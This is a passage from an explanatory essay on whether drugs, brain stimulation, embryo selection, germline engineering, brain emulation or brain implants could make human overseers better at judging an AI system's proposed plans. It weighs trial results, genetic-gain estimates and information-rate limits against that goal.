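Participants found the best selection about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference to that. The drugs did lower the value of the bags participants packed, by a statistically significant but very small amount, apparently about 0.3 per cent of the maximum value.

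The volunteers worked harder for these slightly worse results. Compared with a placebo, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem after methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer after dextroamphetamine, and they moved items in or out of the bag six or seven more times. They spent almost as long on the easiest problems after methylphenidate as on the hardest problems after a placebo. Modafinil had smaller effects on time and moves, which could have been due to chance. The four-minute limit interrupted only about 1 per cent of attempts, so people on the placebo could have persisted for longer, but the volunteers who did persist gained nothing from it.

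The average increase in the bag's value per move also fell after all three drugs, by about as much as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder. Volunteers' first full bags shared fewer items with the best one, which Bowman and colleagues take as a sign that the search had become more random. They suggest that the drugs raise motivation but reduce the quality of effort. That might also explain why earlier studies found mild benefits on tasks with uncertain rewards, where trying things at random can be a good strategy.

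The people who did well without drugs seem to have lost the most. Volunteers whose moves were more productive than average after the placebo tended to fall below average after each drug, while the weaker ones tended to rise above it. If this holds generally, the drugs could make oversight worse, because a government would presumably choose its overseers from among the best performers. The reversal needs replication before anyone relies on it, though. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act in similar ways, yet the people who responded well to one tended to respond badly to the other, which suggests that such a small trial cannot reliably estimate effects on individuals. The researchers also could not predict from standard cognitive tests who would benefit, so a government could not use those tests to decide which overseers should take the drugs.

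The volunteers were looking for solutions, whereas an overseer checks somebody else's. Checking that a bag is under the limit takes a moment, but checking that no better selection exists can be as hard as finding the best one. The economist's search for a harmful interaction among 79,800 pairs is more like the second task. However, she also has nine hours of annexes to read, and persistence helps more there than in a four-minute puzzle.

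### Feeling sure

Whether the economist signs depends on her confidence as well as her reasoning. Kay and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, write that stimulants do not help people who already perform well and can make them perform worse, yet those people mistakenly believe they have improved. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Repantis and colleagues, which concluded that modafinil and methylphenidate may lead people to overestimate their performance.

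Such overestimation would be especially harmful in a tired overseer, because tired people may otherwise notice that they are impaired. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites studies in which sleep-deprived people performed worse and rated their performance correspondingly lower. *The impact of sleep deprivation and alcohol on driving* found that 30 sleep-deprived volunteers' sense of their own impairment tracked how badly they drove. There is little research on this, and *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (2025) calls the findings conflicting. But if tired people usually know that they are impaired, a tired overseer can postpone her decision. A drug that removed the feeling of tiredness but only part of the impairment would make it harder for her to judge when to stop.

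A recent modafinil trial is consistent with this worry but doesn't confirm it. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (2025) reports that participants who had stayed awake for a long time tended to think it safer to fly an aircraft after modafinil than after a placebo. They may have been right, since the drug keeps people alert. They also felt sleepier than the placebo group at some points afterwards, so an overseer who takes modafinil to judge one day's plans may be in a worse state to judge the next day's.

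Even mild overconfidence would be harmful. The overseer described earlier receives 100 reform packages, 20 of them flawed. She understands 30 and rejects the rest, so she never approves a flawed one. Suppose a drug leaves her understanding unchanged but makes her believe she understands 45. If she approves the extra 15 and flaws are as common among them as elsewhere, she lets through 3 flawed packages, and her detection rate falls from 100 to 85 per cent. She also approves 12 more sound packages, so for a while her government may think the drug is working.

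### Currents and magnetic pulses

Brain stimulation appeals to people who want to target one ability rather than make the whole brain more alert. Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a current between electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make nerve cells fire, but it makes them slightly more or less likely to fire. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a coil held near the head. The coil's rapidly changing magnetic field induces currents in the brain that are strong enough to make cells fire, and repeated pulses can change a region's excitability for some time afterwards. Both methods affect larger areas of tissue than electrodes inside the skull do.

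Improving one ability in this way may weaken another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment in which Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh applied tDCS to people learning numerical material. When they stimulated one area, people learned more easily but used what they had learned less automatically. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effect. Other researchers have reported similar trade-offs in mental calculation and visual attention. If the economist used such a device while studying the AI system's unnamed quantities, she might learn their definitions sooner but then have to think harder each time she used them. To choose the right setting, she would have to know in advance which ability she would need for the package.

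These results concern narrow skills, and single-session gains in healthy adults have often been hard to replicate. One reason is that experimenters have many choices, including where to put the electrodes, how strong the current should be, how long it should last and whether to apply it before or during the task. If none of 20 combinations has a real effect, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass the usual test of statistical significance. Participants can also feel tingling under the electrodes, so some may guess whether the stimulation is real or sham and try harder or feel more confident as a result.

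### Small gains, many overseers

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls both nootropics and good sleep "weaksauce", adding that sleep is good but doesn't produce supergeniuses. He guesses that TMS might remove inhibitions or shake people out of unhelpful mental states, but argues that it probably won't raise the cap on insight, because people already reach their peak some of the time without it.

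His argument is stronger for researchers than for judges. A treatment that gives people more good days without improving their best ones does little for a researcher who needs one insight beyond any she has had. But a judge can't choose which day she has to judge a plan, so having fewer bad days would help her with any plan she can follow at her best.

Giving everyone a drug with a small benefit could add no more exceptionally able people than giving a much stronger method to very few. Suppose a drug raised everyone's general ability by 0.21 standard deviations, the average gain on tests with methylphenidate. About 2.4 times as many people would then have an IQ above 160. This calculation assumes that the drug improves general ability and helps the cleverest people as much as anyone else. The trials don't provide good evidence for the first assumption, and the knapsack results are evidence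 against the second. Even if both were true, a method that added three standard deviations would bring as many additional people above 160 if only one person in 3,600 used it.

Small gains in judgement are more useful when a panel reviews each plan. If five overseers review every package independently, each can veto it, and each catches half of the flawed ones, together they miss about 3.1 per cent. A drug that improved their reviewing by 0.21 standard deviations might raise each overseer's detection rate to 58 per cent, and the panel would then miss only 1.3 per cent. Adding two unmedicated reviewers instead would lower the figure to 0.8 per cent, though a larger panel would also veto more sound reforms. Neither change helps if no reviewer can understand the flaw. And if each overseer initially catches only 10 per cent of flaws, the same gain raises that to about 14 per cent, far short of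 what a government would need.

When a decision can't wait for morning and no extra reviewers are available, a stimulant may be worth its risks for an exhausted overseer, provided that she is wary of her own confidence. On ordinary days, she may do as well without drugs. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) compared caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with sleep, exercise and computer training, and concluded that the drugs were no more effective. Kay and colleagues note that about half of adults sleep too little. To get more from its economist, a government could start by giving her the annexes a few days earlier, so that she can sleep before she signs.

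## Could genetic engineering or brain emulation produce far more intelligent overseers?

Stimulants might raise a rested adult's intelligence by the equivalent of two or three IQ points. Advocates of genetic engineering hope to gain 50 or more points by producing children who carry far more of the gene variants linked to high intelligence than anyone has inherited by chance. Brain emulation would copy a person's brain onto a computer, where engineers could speed it up and try to improve it. Companies already sell the weakest form of genetic selection, but nobody has come close to emulating a human brain.

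### What evolution left undone

Anyone who proposes to improve the brain has to explain why evolution hasn't already done it. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen calls this difficulty Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*. If evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably doesn't increase the number of descendants people leave. An easy improvement in intelligence should therefore have a hidden drawback. The law is consistent with the knapsack results. Mutations could have raised dopamine a little at any time, so it's not very surprising that drugs that raise it have drawbacks.

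Benson-Tilsen sees several ways round the law. Harmful mutations build up in the population, and natural selection removes them only up to a point, because it works through differences in how many children people have. Selection in a laboratory could be much stronger. Food was also limited during human evolution, whereas people who have plenty of it could support a brain that uses more energy. People may also value intelligence enough to accept a change that leaves them with fewer descendants. Engineers can also use things that weren't available to evolution, such as metal wires and electric power.

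Stronger genetic selection for intelligence doesn't require any new understanding of the brain. Researchers only have to identify existing variants associated with higher intelligence and combine more of them in one genome.

### Choosing among embryos

To build a polygenic score for intelligence, researchers collect the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. At each of the many places where genomes commonly differ, they estimate how much better carriers of one variant do on the tests than carriers of the other. The differences are tiny, but there are thousands of them. Researchers calculate a person's score by adding up their variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. They rate the score by the share of the variance in test results that it explains. The square root of that share is the correlation between score and results, so a score that explains 12 per cent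 of the variance has a correlation of about 0.35.

Embryo selection uses such a score during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs and removes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads the DNA and calculates the scores. The parents then choose which embryo to implant. Nobody alters any DNA. The obstacle is that a couple has few embryos, all of them siblings, and siblings vary only half as much genetically as the whole population, as the geneticist Sasha Gusev explains in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The expected gain in IQ points from picking the best embryo over an average one is approximately

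gain = 15 × k × √(V / 2)

where V is the share of variance that the score explains through the child's own genes, and k is the number of standard deviations by which the best of a batch exceeds the average. For five embryos k is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54.

V is usually smaller than the share that a score explains among unrelated people. Families pass on money, schools and neighbourhoods along with genes, so a score built from unrelated people partly reflects variants that are more common in well-off families. That part doesn't help compare two embryos that would grow up in the same home. Companies therefore need to test their scores on pairs of siblings to see how much predictive power remains, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains.

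Published estimates of the gain differ mainly because they use different values of V. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. *Embryo selection*, a cost-benefit analysis, estimated a gain of about 3 points from choosing the best of ten embryos using the best score available in 2016, and 9 points using a score that captured everything common variants could explain. Gusev's ceiling is lower because he based it on a large study of siblings.

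The largest recent claim comes from Nucleus Genomics, a startup that announced a set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026 and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies* (2026), that figure compares the best of ten embryos with the worst. The gain from implanting the best embryo instead of an average one is half that, about 7 points.

| Score | V | Gain from the best of ten embryos, by the formula |
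|---|---|---|
| Score in use when Gusev wrote | 4.9% | 3.6 points |
| Best possible score, according to Gusev | 14% | 6.1 points |
| Vitruvian, according to Nucleus | 19% | 7.1 points |
| Best possible score in *Embryo selection* | 33% | 9.4 points |

Nucleus's figure of 19 per cent could be consistent with Gusev's ceiling of 14 per cent, because the two measure different things. Gusev's is a share of the variance in cognitive test results, while Nucleus's is a share of the variance in underlying ability, after a correction for the errors of the short test the company used. If 60 per cent of the variance in that test's results reflected real differences in ability, Nucleus's 19 per cent would be about 11 per cent of the variance in results. However, the figure comes from the company's own whitepaper. Nucleus also tested the score only on siblings of European ancestry, and such scores usually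 predict less well for people of other ancestries.

A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, an American industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately tell which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides could be right, because an average gain can be real while individual choices often turn out wrong. If Nucleus's 19 per cent is correct and siblings' IQs have a correlation of about 0.5, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow into the more intelligent adult only about 64 per cent of the time. Karavani and colleagues studied real families with many children and found that the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

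The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. Scientists have no agreed standard for how accurate a score must be, and little compels companies to reveal the studies behind their products (Live Science, 2026). Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence in December 2026, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

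A seven-point gain is more than twice the gain from a stimulant, and it would last for life. If an overseer's skill at reviewing plans rose in step with her IQ, a reviewer who caught 10 per cent of flawed plans would catch about 21 per cent with seven more points. Choosing among more embryos would add little. In Gusev's simulations of selection for education, the best of ten embryos gained about ten months of schooling, and gaining another ten months took a thousand embryos. With Vitruvian's claimed accuracy, a 50-point gain would take more than 10²⁶ embryos, so a gain that large would require something other than choosing among one couple's embryos.

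### The 50-point calculation

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years, but thought that eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make very large changes possible. Benson-Tilsen prefers germline engineering, which also depends on stem cells. It means producing a child from a cell whose genome contains many chosen variants, which the child would pass on to their own children.

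One method, iterated meiotic selection, would repeat embryo selection many times without any births in between. Technicians would induce meiosis in stem cells. Meiosis is the division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and puts half of them into each egg or sperm. The technicians would score the resulting cells, combine the best ones, and put the combined cells through meiosis again. Another method would select the best individual chromosomes and assemble them in one cell.

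A third possibility is to change the variants directly with CRISPR, a tool that cuts and alters DNA at chosen places. Each variant has a tiny effect, so technicians would have to make many changes in the same cell. Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-testing company Herasight says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that such editing "may be quite a few years away".

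Even a cell with the right genome could not yet become a healthy child. Chemical marks on a cell's DNA, called its epigenetic state, control which genes it uses, and an embryo needs the particular patterns of marks found in eggs and sperm to develop. A stem cell grown in a dish has a different pattern. Nobody fully understands which patterns lead to healthy development, or how to give them to a cell that lacks them. Benson-Tilsen regards this as the main bottleneck. A possible shortcut is to use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, which already have the right marks.

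He estimates that iterated meiotic selection could raise a cell's polygenic score by more than 10 standard deviations, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, once somebody can induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in the laboratory. Existing scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is at least √0.12, or about 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. Each standard deviation of score then adds a third of a standard deviation of IQ, so 10 standard deviations of score add 3.3 of IQ, or 50 points. If reviewing skill again rose by one standard deviation for each standard deviation of IQ, the overseer who caught 10 per cent of flawed plans would catch about 98 per cent.

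The gain here must also come entirely from a child's own genes, so the calculation should use V rather than the share of variance explained among strangers. The objection about family background therefore lowers the estimate, but by less than one might expect, because the gain depends on the square root of V. The 4.9 per cent score that Gusev described would still give 33 points, and his ceiling of 14 per cent would give 56.

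Extrapolation is a more serious problem. In a population that followed the bell curve exactly, about one person in 10²³ would score 10 standard deviations above average, so nobody ever has. In *FAQ*, his reply to people who think AGI will come too soon for these methods, Benson-Tilsen argues that germline engineering probably doesn't need end-to-end testing, because billions of living people amount to a natural experiment. But those people carry ordinary mixtures of variants, so studying them can't show what happens when one person has nearly all the favourable ones. A critic who replied to the *FAQ* called it a grave error to assume that small effects keep adding up without side effects, which would take decades to measure.

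Farm animals provide some evidence for both sides. Breeders have pushed chickens far outside the range of their ancestors. Modern meat birds grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s, but many have leg and heart problems. Benson-Tilsen accepts that pushing any score too far is dangerous because it might produce too large a brain or too fast a metabolism, so he expects developers to stop at some point.

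Side effects can also come from variants that affect several traits. According to a press release from the American Friends of the Hebrew University, the genes linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. In *New cause area*, a March 2026 appeal to the effective altruism movement, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges a correlation of about 0.2 between IQ and autism, though he says that most other psychiatric conditions are less common among people with high IQs. A correlation of 0.2 hardly matters for a gain of 7 points. But if the genetic scores for IQ and autism are correlated to the same degree, raising the IQ score by 10 standard deviations would raise the autism score by 2, which would put an average child at about the 98th percentile. Benson-Tilsen proposes selecting against autism and other unwanted traits at the same time, which would leave less room to select for intelligence.

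Even a 50-point gain is less than half of Benson-Tilsen's goal of 7 standard deviations, which corresponds to an IQ of 205. To reach that on average, developers would have to raise the score by about 21 standard deviations. A large number of births could substitute for some of that increase, because engineered children would still differ in their other genes and their upbringing. If their average were 3.3 standard deviations above the mean and the bell curve held at the extremes, about one in 20,000 would reach 7, or around five in a programme of 100,000 births. Benson-Tilsen also values scale because he thinks wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight are harder to engineer than IQ, so people who combine them with great intelligence would have to turn up by chance.

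### Editing an adult brain

None of this can help the economist, who is already an adult. Adult gene editing would try to put favourable variants into her brain cells. The skull, the membranes under it, the immune system and the blood-brain barrier (a lining of the blood vessels that keeps most substances out of the brain) all stand in the way. Some cells would never receive the editing molecules, which can also damage the DNA of those that do.

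Even if gene edits could be delivered perfectly to an adult's brain, they would arrive after much of its development was over. Many of the genes that shape intelligence act while the brain is growing, and some are no longer active in adults. By adulthood the brain has pruned many of its long connections, forms new ones much more slowly, and has enclosed some of its structures in protein nets that hold them in place. A child's developing brain can adjust to a genetic change so that its parts keep working together, but an adult brain is much less able to do this.

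Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling for adult editing at 2 or 3 standard deviations. A gain of 2 would greatly help a government that needs overseers now, since on the same assumption as before it would raise a detection rate of 10 per cent to about 76. But the ceiling is a guess, and testing it would take a long time. Researchers might have to wait a year after treating a volunteer to measure any change, and they would then have only one result. Volunteers who took the same tests repeatedly would improve through practice. Animal studies could show whether the treatment was safe, but animal intelligence tests are a poor guide to human reasoning. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects adult methods to take decades, though he says he would probably join a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop them if one existed.

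His survey includes two other biological methods for adults. One would use signalling molecules to return parts of the brain to something like a child's capacity for learning, though he says he hasn't studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense. The other would transplant more than 100 million lab-grown nerve cells into the brain. Doctors have tried smaller transplants to treat brain damage, but nobody knows how to grow cells of high enough quality, and the new cells might not connect usefully with the old ones.

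### Running a brain on a computer

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to preserve it, image it finely enough to see the connections between cells, trace every cell in the images, and learn how each kind of cell behaves. A computer could then simulate all the cells together. The largest brain that scientists have completely mapped is that of an adult fruit fly, whose wiring diagram a research consortium published in 2024. It has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion, or some 600,000 times as many.

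A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what neurons do. Benson-Tilsen writes that scientists have some understanding of processes in a neuron that take less than a second, but that nobody knows much about those that take more than five seconds. He thinks the slow processes are essential to the kinds of thinking that matter here, and that most emulation researchers don't study them because they have enough other problems.

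Carlsmith likes emulation because a computer could run a mind quickly and copy it. A thousand copies of the economist could divide her 79,800 pairs of measures and check about 80 each. Copies would help less with a hard step, because a step too hard for her would be too hard for all of them. They would also share her training and blind spots, so they would not be the independent reviewers assumed in the earlier calculation about panels. To raise her ability, engineers would have to modify the emulated mind, and they would have no population of emulated minds to learn from.

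Benson-Tilsen considers emulation more dangerous than the other routes, partly for the reasons that attract Carlsmith. An emulation has no skull to limit its size, so a partly successful project could give AI developers a major advance towards AGI, which he wants to delay. The other methods make small changes to a working human brain, whereas researchers would have to build an entire emulation before they could tell whether it worked, and each full test would be extremely expensive. They would also fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever made the simulation run, so the result might think well but have distorted values. He is particularly worried about the deep brain structures that strongly influence what people want, because they are more varied than the cortex and harder to model. He would not recommend funding an emulation project unless someone first changed his mind about safety.

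### Who pays, and what the law allows

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, held a themed round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment" with $2 million to $4 million to give away, and Benson-Tilsen was one of the recommenders who assessed the applications. His list of projects gave the most space to germline work, including research on the epigenetic state of eggs and sperm. Private investors have put much more into companies that sell genetic tests. Nucleus alone had raised about $32 million by January 2025. It started with tests for adults and moved into scoring embryos that year. Benson-Tilsen expects the commercial work to help indirectly, because more parents want to reduce the risk of disease, which the same laboratory techniques can do.

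In the United States, companies can sell embryo selection, but since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. British law also forbids implanting edited embryos. In China, a court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019 after he announced the first gene-edited babies. Some scholars also want tighter rules on selection. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) urges policymakers to consider banning it, with a possible later exception for serious late-onset diseases. Benson-Tilsen thinks the legal obstacles will give way once the methods have proved safe, though he estimates that only about 30 per cent of the public accepts genetic selection for intelligence.

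### Twenty years of growing up

A critic replying to *New cause area* pointed out that a child engineered today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher. Nobody can yet engineer such a child. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the method is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years.

Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody should put the probability of AGI arriving within 15 years above 80 per cent. In his view, AI systems get most of their abilities from imitating what people have written, and they remain far behind people at learning from few examples and forming new concepts. If so, rapid progress so far does not show that developers have the ideas they need for AGI. One reader of the *FAQ* objected that newer training methods, in which a system practises tasks and is graded automatically, can produce skills that the people who wrote the tasks never had. Even someone who accepts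 Benson-Tilsen's argument could give AGI a 60 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years and prefer to work on something faster.

He also has an argument for people who do expect AGI soon. It assumes that AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and that enough highly intelligent people would make the world safe whenever they arrived. Faster research that produced them in 40 years instead of 50 would help only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between years 40 and 50. The probability of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the benefit is still about 1 per cent, which he considers very valuable when extinction is at stake.

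The result depends heavily on the yearly chance. If that chance is 20 per cent, the result falls to about 0.01 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the new people would certainly succeed, so any doubt about that reduces the benefit in proportion. If they had a one in four chance of success, the 5 per cent would become a little over 1 per cent.

Benson-Tilsen's last argument supposes that governments have halted AI development, as Yudkowsky and Soares demand. He argues that a halt will probably fail eventually, so the world should use the time to prepare a way out, and more intelligent people are one of the few available. If they were the only one, bringing them forward by a year would be worth as much as extending the halt by a year. Without a halt, engineered judges would arrive too late. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 60 times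 in 20 years. No such trend is likely to last that long, but a one-off gain of 50 IQ points would still offset only a small part of the growth.

Even during a long halt, a government could not count on getting overseers from such a programme. Benson-Tilsen insists that nobody should press parents to have engineered children for the good of humanity. Ishii points out that children chosen for a trait may not meet their parents' expectations, partly because they will make their own decisions. Some people born with the ability to judge an AI system's plans would choose other work.

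## What could a brain-computer interface add to an overseer's thinking?

Genetic engineering can't help the economist who is already working, but surgeons can put an implant in an adult's brain. Elon Musk argues that people communicate too slowly, and that a faster connection to computers would let them work in symbiosis with AI. Implants have let people who had lost their speech hold conversations again, but nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person reason better. Slow communication also seems to be a small part of why the economist can't judge the reform.

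### From nerve cells to sentences

When a neuron fires, the voltage around it changes for about a thousandth of a second, and a fine electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre can detect the change. An electrode on the surface of the brain detects the combined activity of many thousands of cells, and one on the scalp detects a blurred version of that. A program called a decoder converts the recordings into words or movements. To train it, researchers ask a volunteer to attempt particular sentences or movements, and it learns which patterns of activity go with each.

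*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on the ethics of neural interfaces, describes a speech implant that Willett and colleagues reported in 2023. They recorded 192 channels from the motor and premotor cortex, which prepare and issue commands to the muscles. When the volunteer, who could no longer speak intelligibly, tried to say something, a neural network converted the firing of brain cells into probabilities for each speech sound, and a language model then produced a likely sentence. The essay compares this to repairing a broken wire between intention and action, since the decoder works on commands meant for the mouth. Tang and colleagues instead recorded from brain areas less directly involved in controlling muscles. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, to reconstruct language that people were hearing or imagining. Participants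 could spoil the reconstruction by deliberately thinking of something else.

All of these devices read from the brain. To write to it, a device passes current through an electrode to make nearby neurons fire. A cochlear implant does this with about 20 electrodes along the hearing nerve, and many deaf people learn to understand speech with one. In adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, the device monitors a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second deep in the brain and adjusts the current as the rhythm changes. Electrodes in the cortex can also produce a sense of touch, which helps people control a robotic arm. These devices supply sensations or alter rhythms. The economist would need one that supplies a concept, or the ability to see whether a conclusion follows, and no existing implant does anything like that.

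### Results in patients

Willett and colleagues' volunteer produced 62 words a minute, with nearly one word in four wrong. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported a slower but far more accurate system. Their volunteer, a man with motor neurone disease, had 256 electrodes in his brain and produced about 32 words a minute, about 97 per cent of them correct.

Typing has also improved. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes T18, a paralysed man who types by attempting 30 finger movements on an imaginary keyboard. He began at 30 to 40 characters a minute and reached 110 with practice. The decoder's design didn't change and its accuracy stayed stable, so much of the gain probably came from his own learning.

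Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. Its first volunteer received it in January 2024 and could soon use it to move a cursor and play chess, although some threads later slipped out of his brain. The company reported 12 recipients by September 2025. Another company, Synchron, places a mesh of 16 electrodes in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, which avoids open brain surgery but gives a much coarser signal.

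These speeds partly reflect the software that fills gaps in the signal. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, warns that a language model can complete a half-decoded sentence so fluently that nobody notices it isn't what the user meant. She suggests that researchers keep the neural recordings the same and vary only the AI assistance, to see how much each contributes. Wrong completions could be a worse problem for an overseer than for a patient asking for a drink, because a language model favours likely sentences and the economist's most valuable remark may be an unlikely objection.

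The volunteers gained a great deal because they had lost their speech or the use of their hands. A healthy economist can already dictate or type faster than any of these systems allows.

### Ten bits a second

Musk said in 2018 that Neuralink's purpose was a connection fast enough for people to be "symbiotic with AI", and that fingers were "just too slow". If he is right, people form ideas faster than they can type or speak them.

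*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) tested this idea by measuring how much information people can handle in a second. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so ten bits are enough to choose among 1,024. A skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The table applies the same conversion to the implants, assuming five characters to a word, with no deduction for errors.

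| Means of communication | Speed | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes attempted handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Implant that decodes attempted typing (T18) | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (Davis, 2024) | 32 words a minute | 2.7 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (Willett and colleagues, 2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
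| Skilled typing | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 words a minute | 13 |

To test whether typing is slow because fingers are slow, Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second, and took about as long to solve it. If his hands were the main obstacle, solving should have taken much longer. A champion at memorising the order of a pack of cards managed about 18 bits a second.

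The senses collect about a billion bits a second, but people act on only about 10. Zheng and Meister conclude that most of this reduction happens inside the brain. They predict that Elon Musk would exchange about 10 bits a second with a computer through a brain implant, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

Critics have challenged the figure in two ways. The first is about how to count bits. Zheng and Meister collected estimates ranging from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, including 39 for speech from a study of 17 languages. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) reports that 39 is the rate for speech sounds, and that an estimate based on words gives about 13. The lower figure is probably the better guide to meaning, because a listener who has recognised a word doesn't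 need every sound in it.

The other challenge comes from a published comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, summarised in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026). They object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Staying upright on a moving bus, for example, requires constant small corrections that typing tests don't measure. But Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Approving a tax reform is a conscious task, so the objection doesn't help the case for implants as aids to judgement.

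Measurements of natural behaviour can't rule out a faster inner stream of thought that never shows up in speech or movement. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, accepts this but doubts that such a stream runs many times faster. His evidence, which is suggestive but not conclusive, is that brain rhythms have nearly the same frequencies across mammals, even though brain volume grew several thousandfold during their evolution. One possible explanation is that brains must keep time with muscles, which contract at similar speeds in all mammals.

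Jiang more usefully separates three things that people call bandwidth: how many signals a device can record, how much a decoder can extract from them, and how much the user can form, check and endorse. The amount a user can endorse grows much more slowly than the number of signals a device can record. An implant might detect a word that its user was only considering, and she would still have to decide whether she meant it. Jiang therefore expects large early gains, especially for people with paralysis, and smaller ones as the user becomes the limit. Even a healthy person who went from 10 bits a second to the highest figure in Zheng and Meister's collection would be only five times faster, and AI progress would soon cancel a fixed gain like that.

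### Getting the plan in, or understanding it

The economist doesn't need a faster way to express her opinion of the package. Approving or rejecting it takes one bit. If she finds that two measures clash, identifying that pair among the 79,800 possible ones takes about 16 bits, or less than two seconds at Zheng and Meister's rate.

Getting the plan into her head takes longer. At the reading rates Zheng and Meister list, nine hours of annexes contain roughly 1 to 1.5 million bits. A home internet connection could deliver that to an implant in about a hundredth of a second, but no one knows how a brain could absorb it anywhere near that fast. If the implant let her read twice as fast, it would save four and a half hours. She would still have to think about the contents, and checking every pair of measures at one minute each would take 1,330 hours, or 33 working weeks. Reading is less than 1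 per cent of the total, so even instantaneous reading would hardly bring the verdict forward.

She can't shorten those weeks by checking many pairs at once. Zheng and Meister point out that conscious thought handles one task at a time, and that even chess grandmasters examine lines of play one after another. No one yet knows why conscious thought is limited this way when the parts of the brain that process vision do millions of things in parallel. An implant that removed this limit would help an overseer far more than a faster keyboard would, but more electrodes alone would not remove it.

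Chess also shows that the 10-bit figure reveals little about the quality of thought. A player with about 30 legal moves makes a five-bit choice, and a grandmaster may spend 20 minutes on it. Her rate is then about 0.004 bits a second, far lower than that of a beginner who moves at once. The 10-bit figure is the fastest rate at which people can choose among familiar options in well-practised tasks. It undermines Musk's argument that people's fingers hold them back, but it can't show whether some other kind of implant would help the economist choose better.

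Licklider's working diary showed that preparation took up 85 per cent of his thinking time. If the same were true of the economist, a device that did all her preparation instantly would make her nearly seven times as fast. But an ordinary computer can now do most of that work, and she can read the results on a screen, so the diary gives Musk's view little support.

### A million connections

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that an implant could improve thinking itself by adding connections between parts of the brain that aren't directly linked. Electrodes in one area could record signals, and a wire could carry them to electrodes in another, perhaps faster than nerve fibres do. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but about half of a human's. It uses a lot of energy and space, so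 evolution probably wouldn't have expanded it unless fast communication between distant areas mattered.

He thinks this would probably need more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Both the million figure and the effect are guesses, but the gap is at least a hundredfold, which would take about 13 years to close if the number of connections doubled every two years.

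Electrodes also damage the tissue they enter. Researchers call the ratio of neurons killed to neurons recorded the "butcher number", and Benson-Tilsen says that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. A million electrodes that each killed ten neurons would destroy only about 0.01 per cent of the brain's 86 billion, but the dead cells would be concentrated in the areas the device was meant to connect. Electrodes can also tear blood vessels and cause scarring that weakens the signal.

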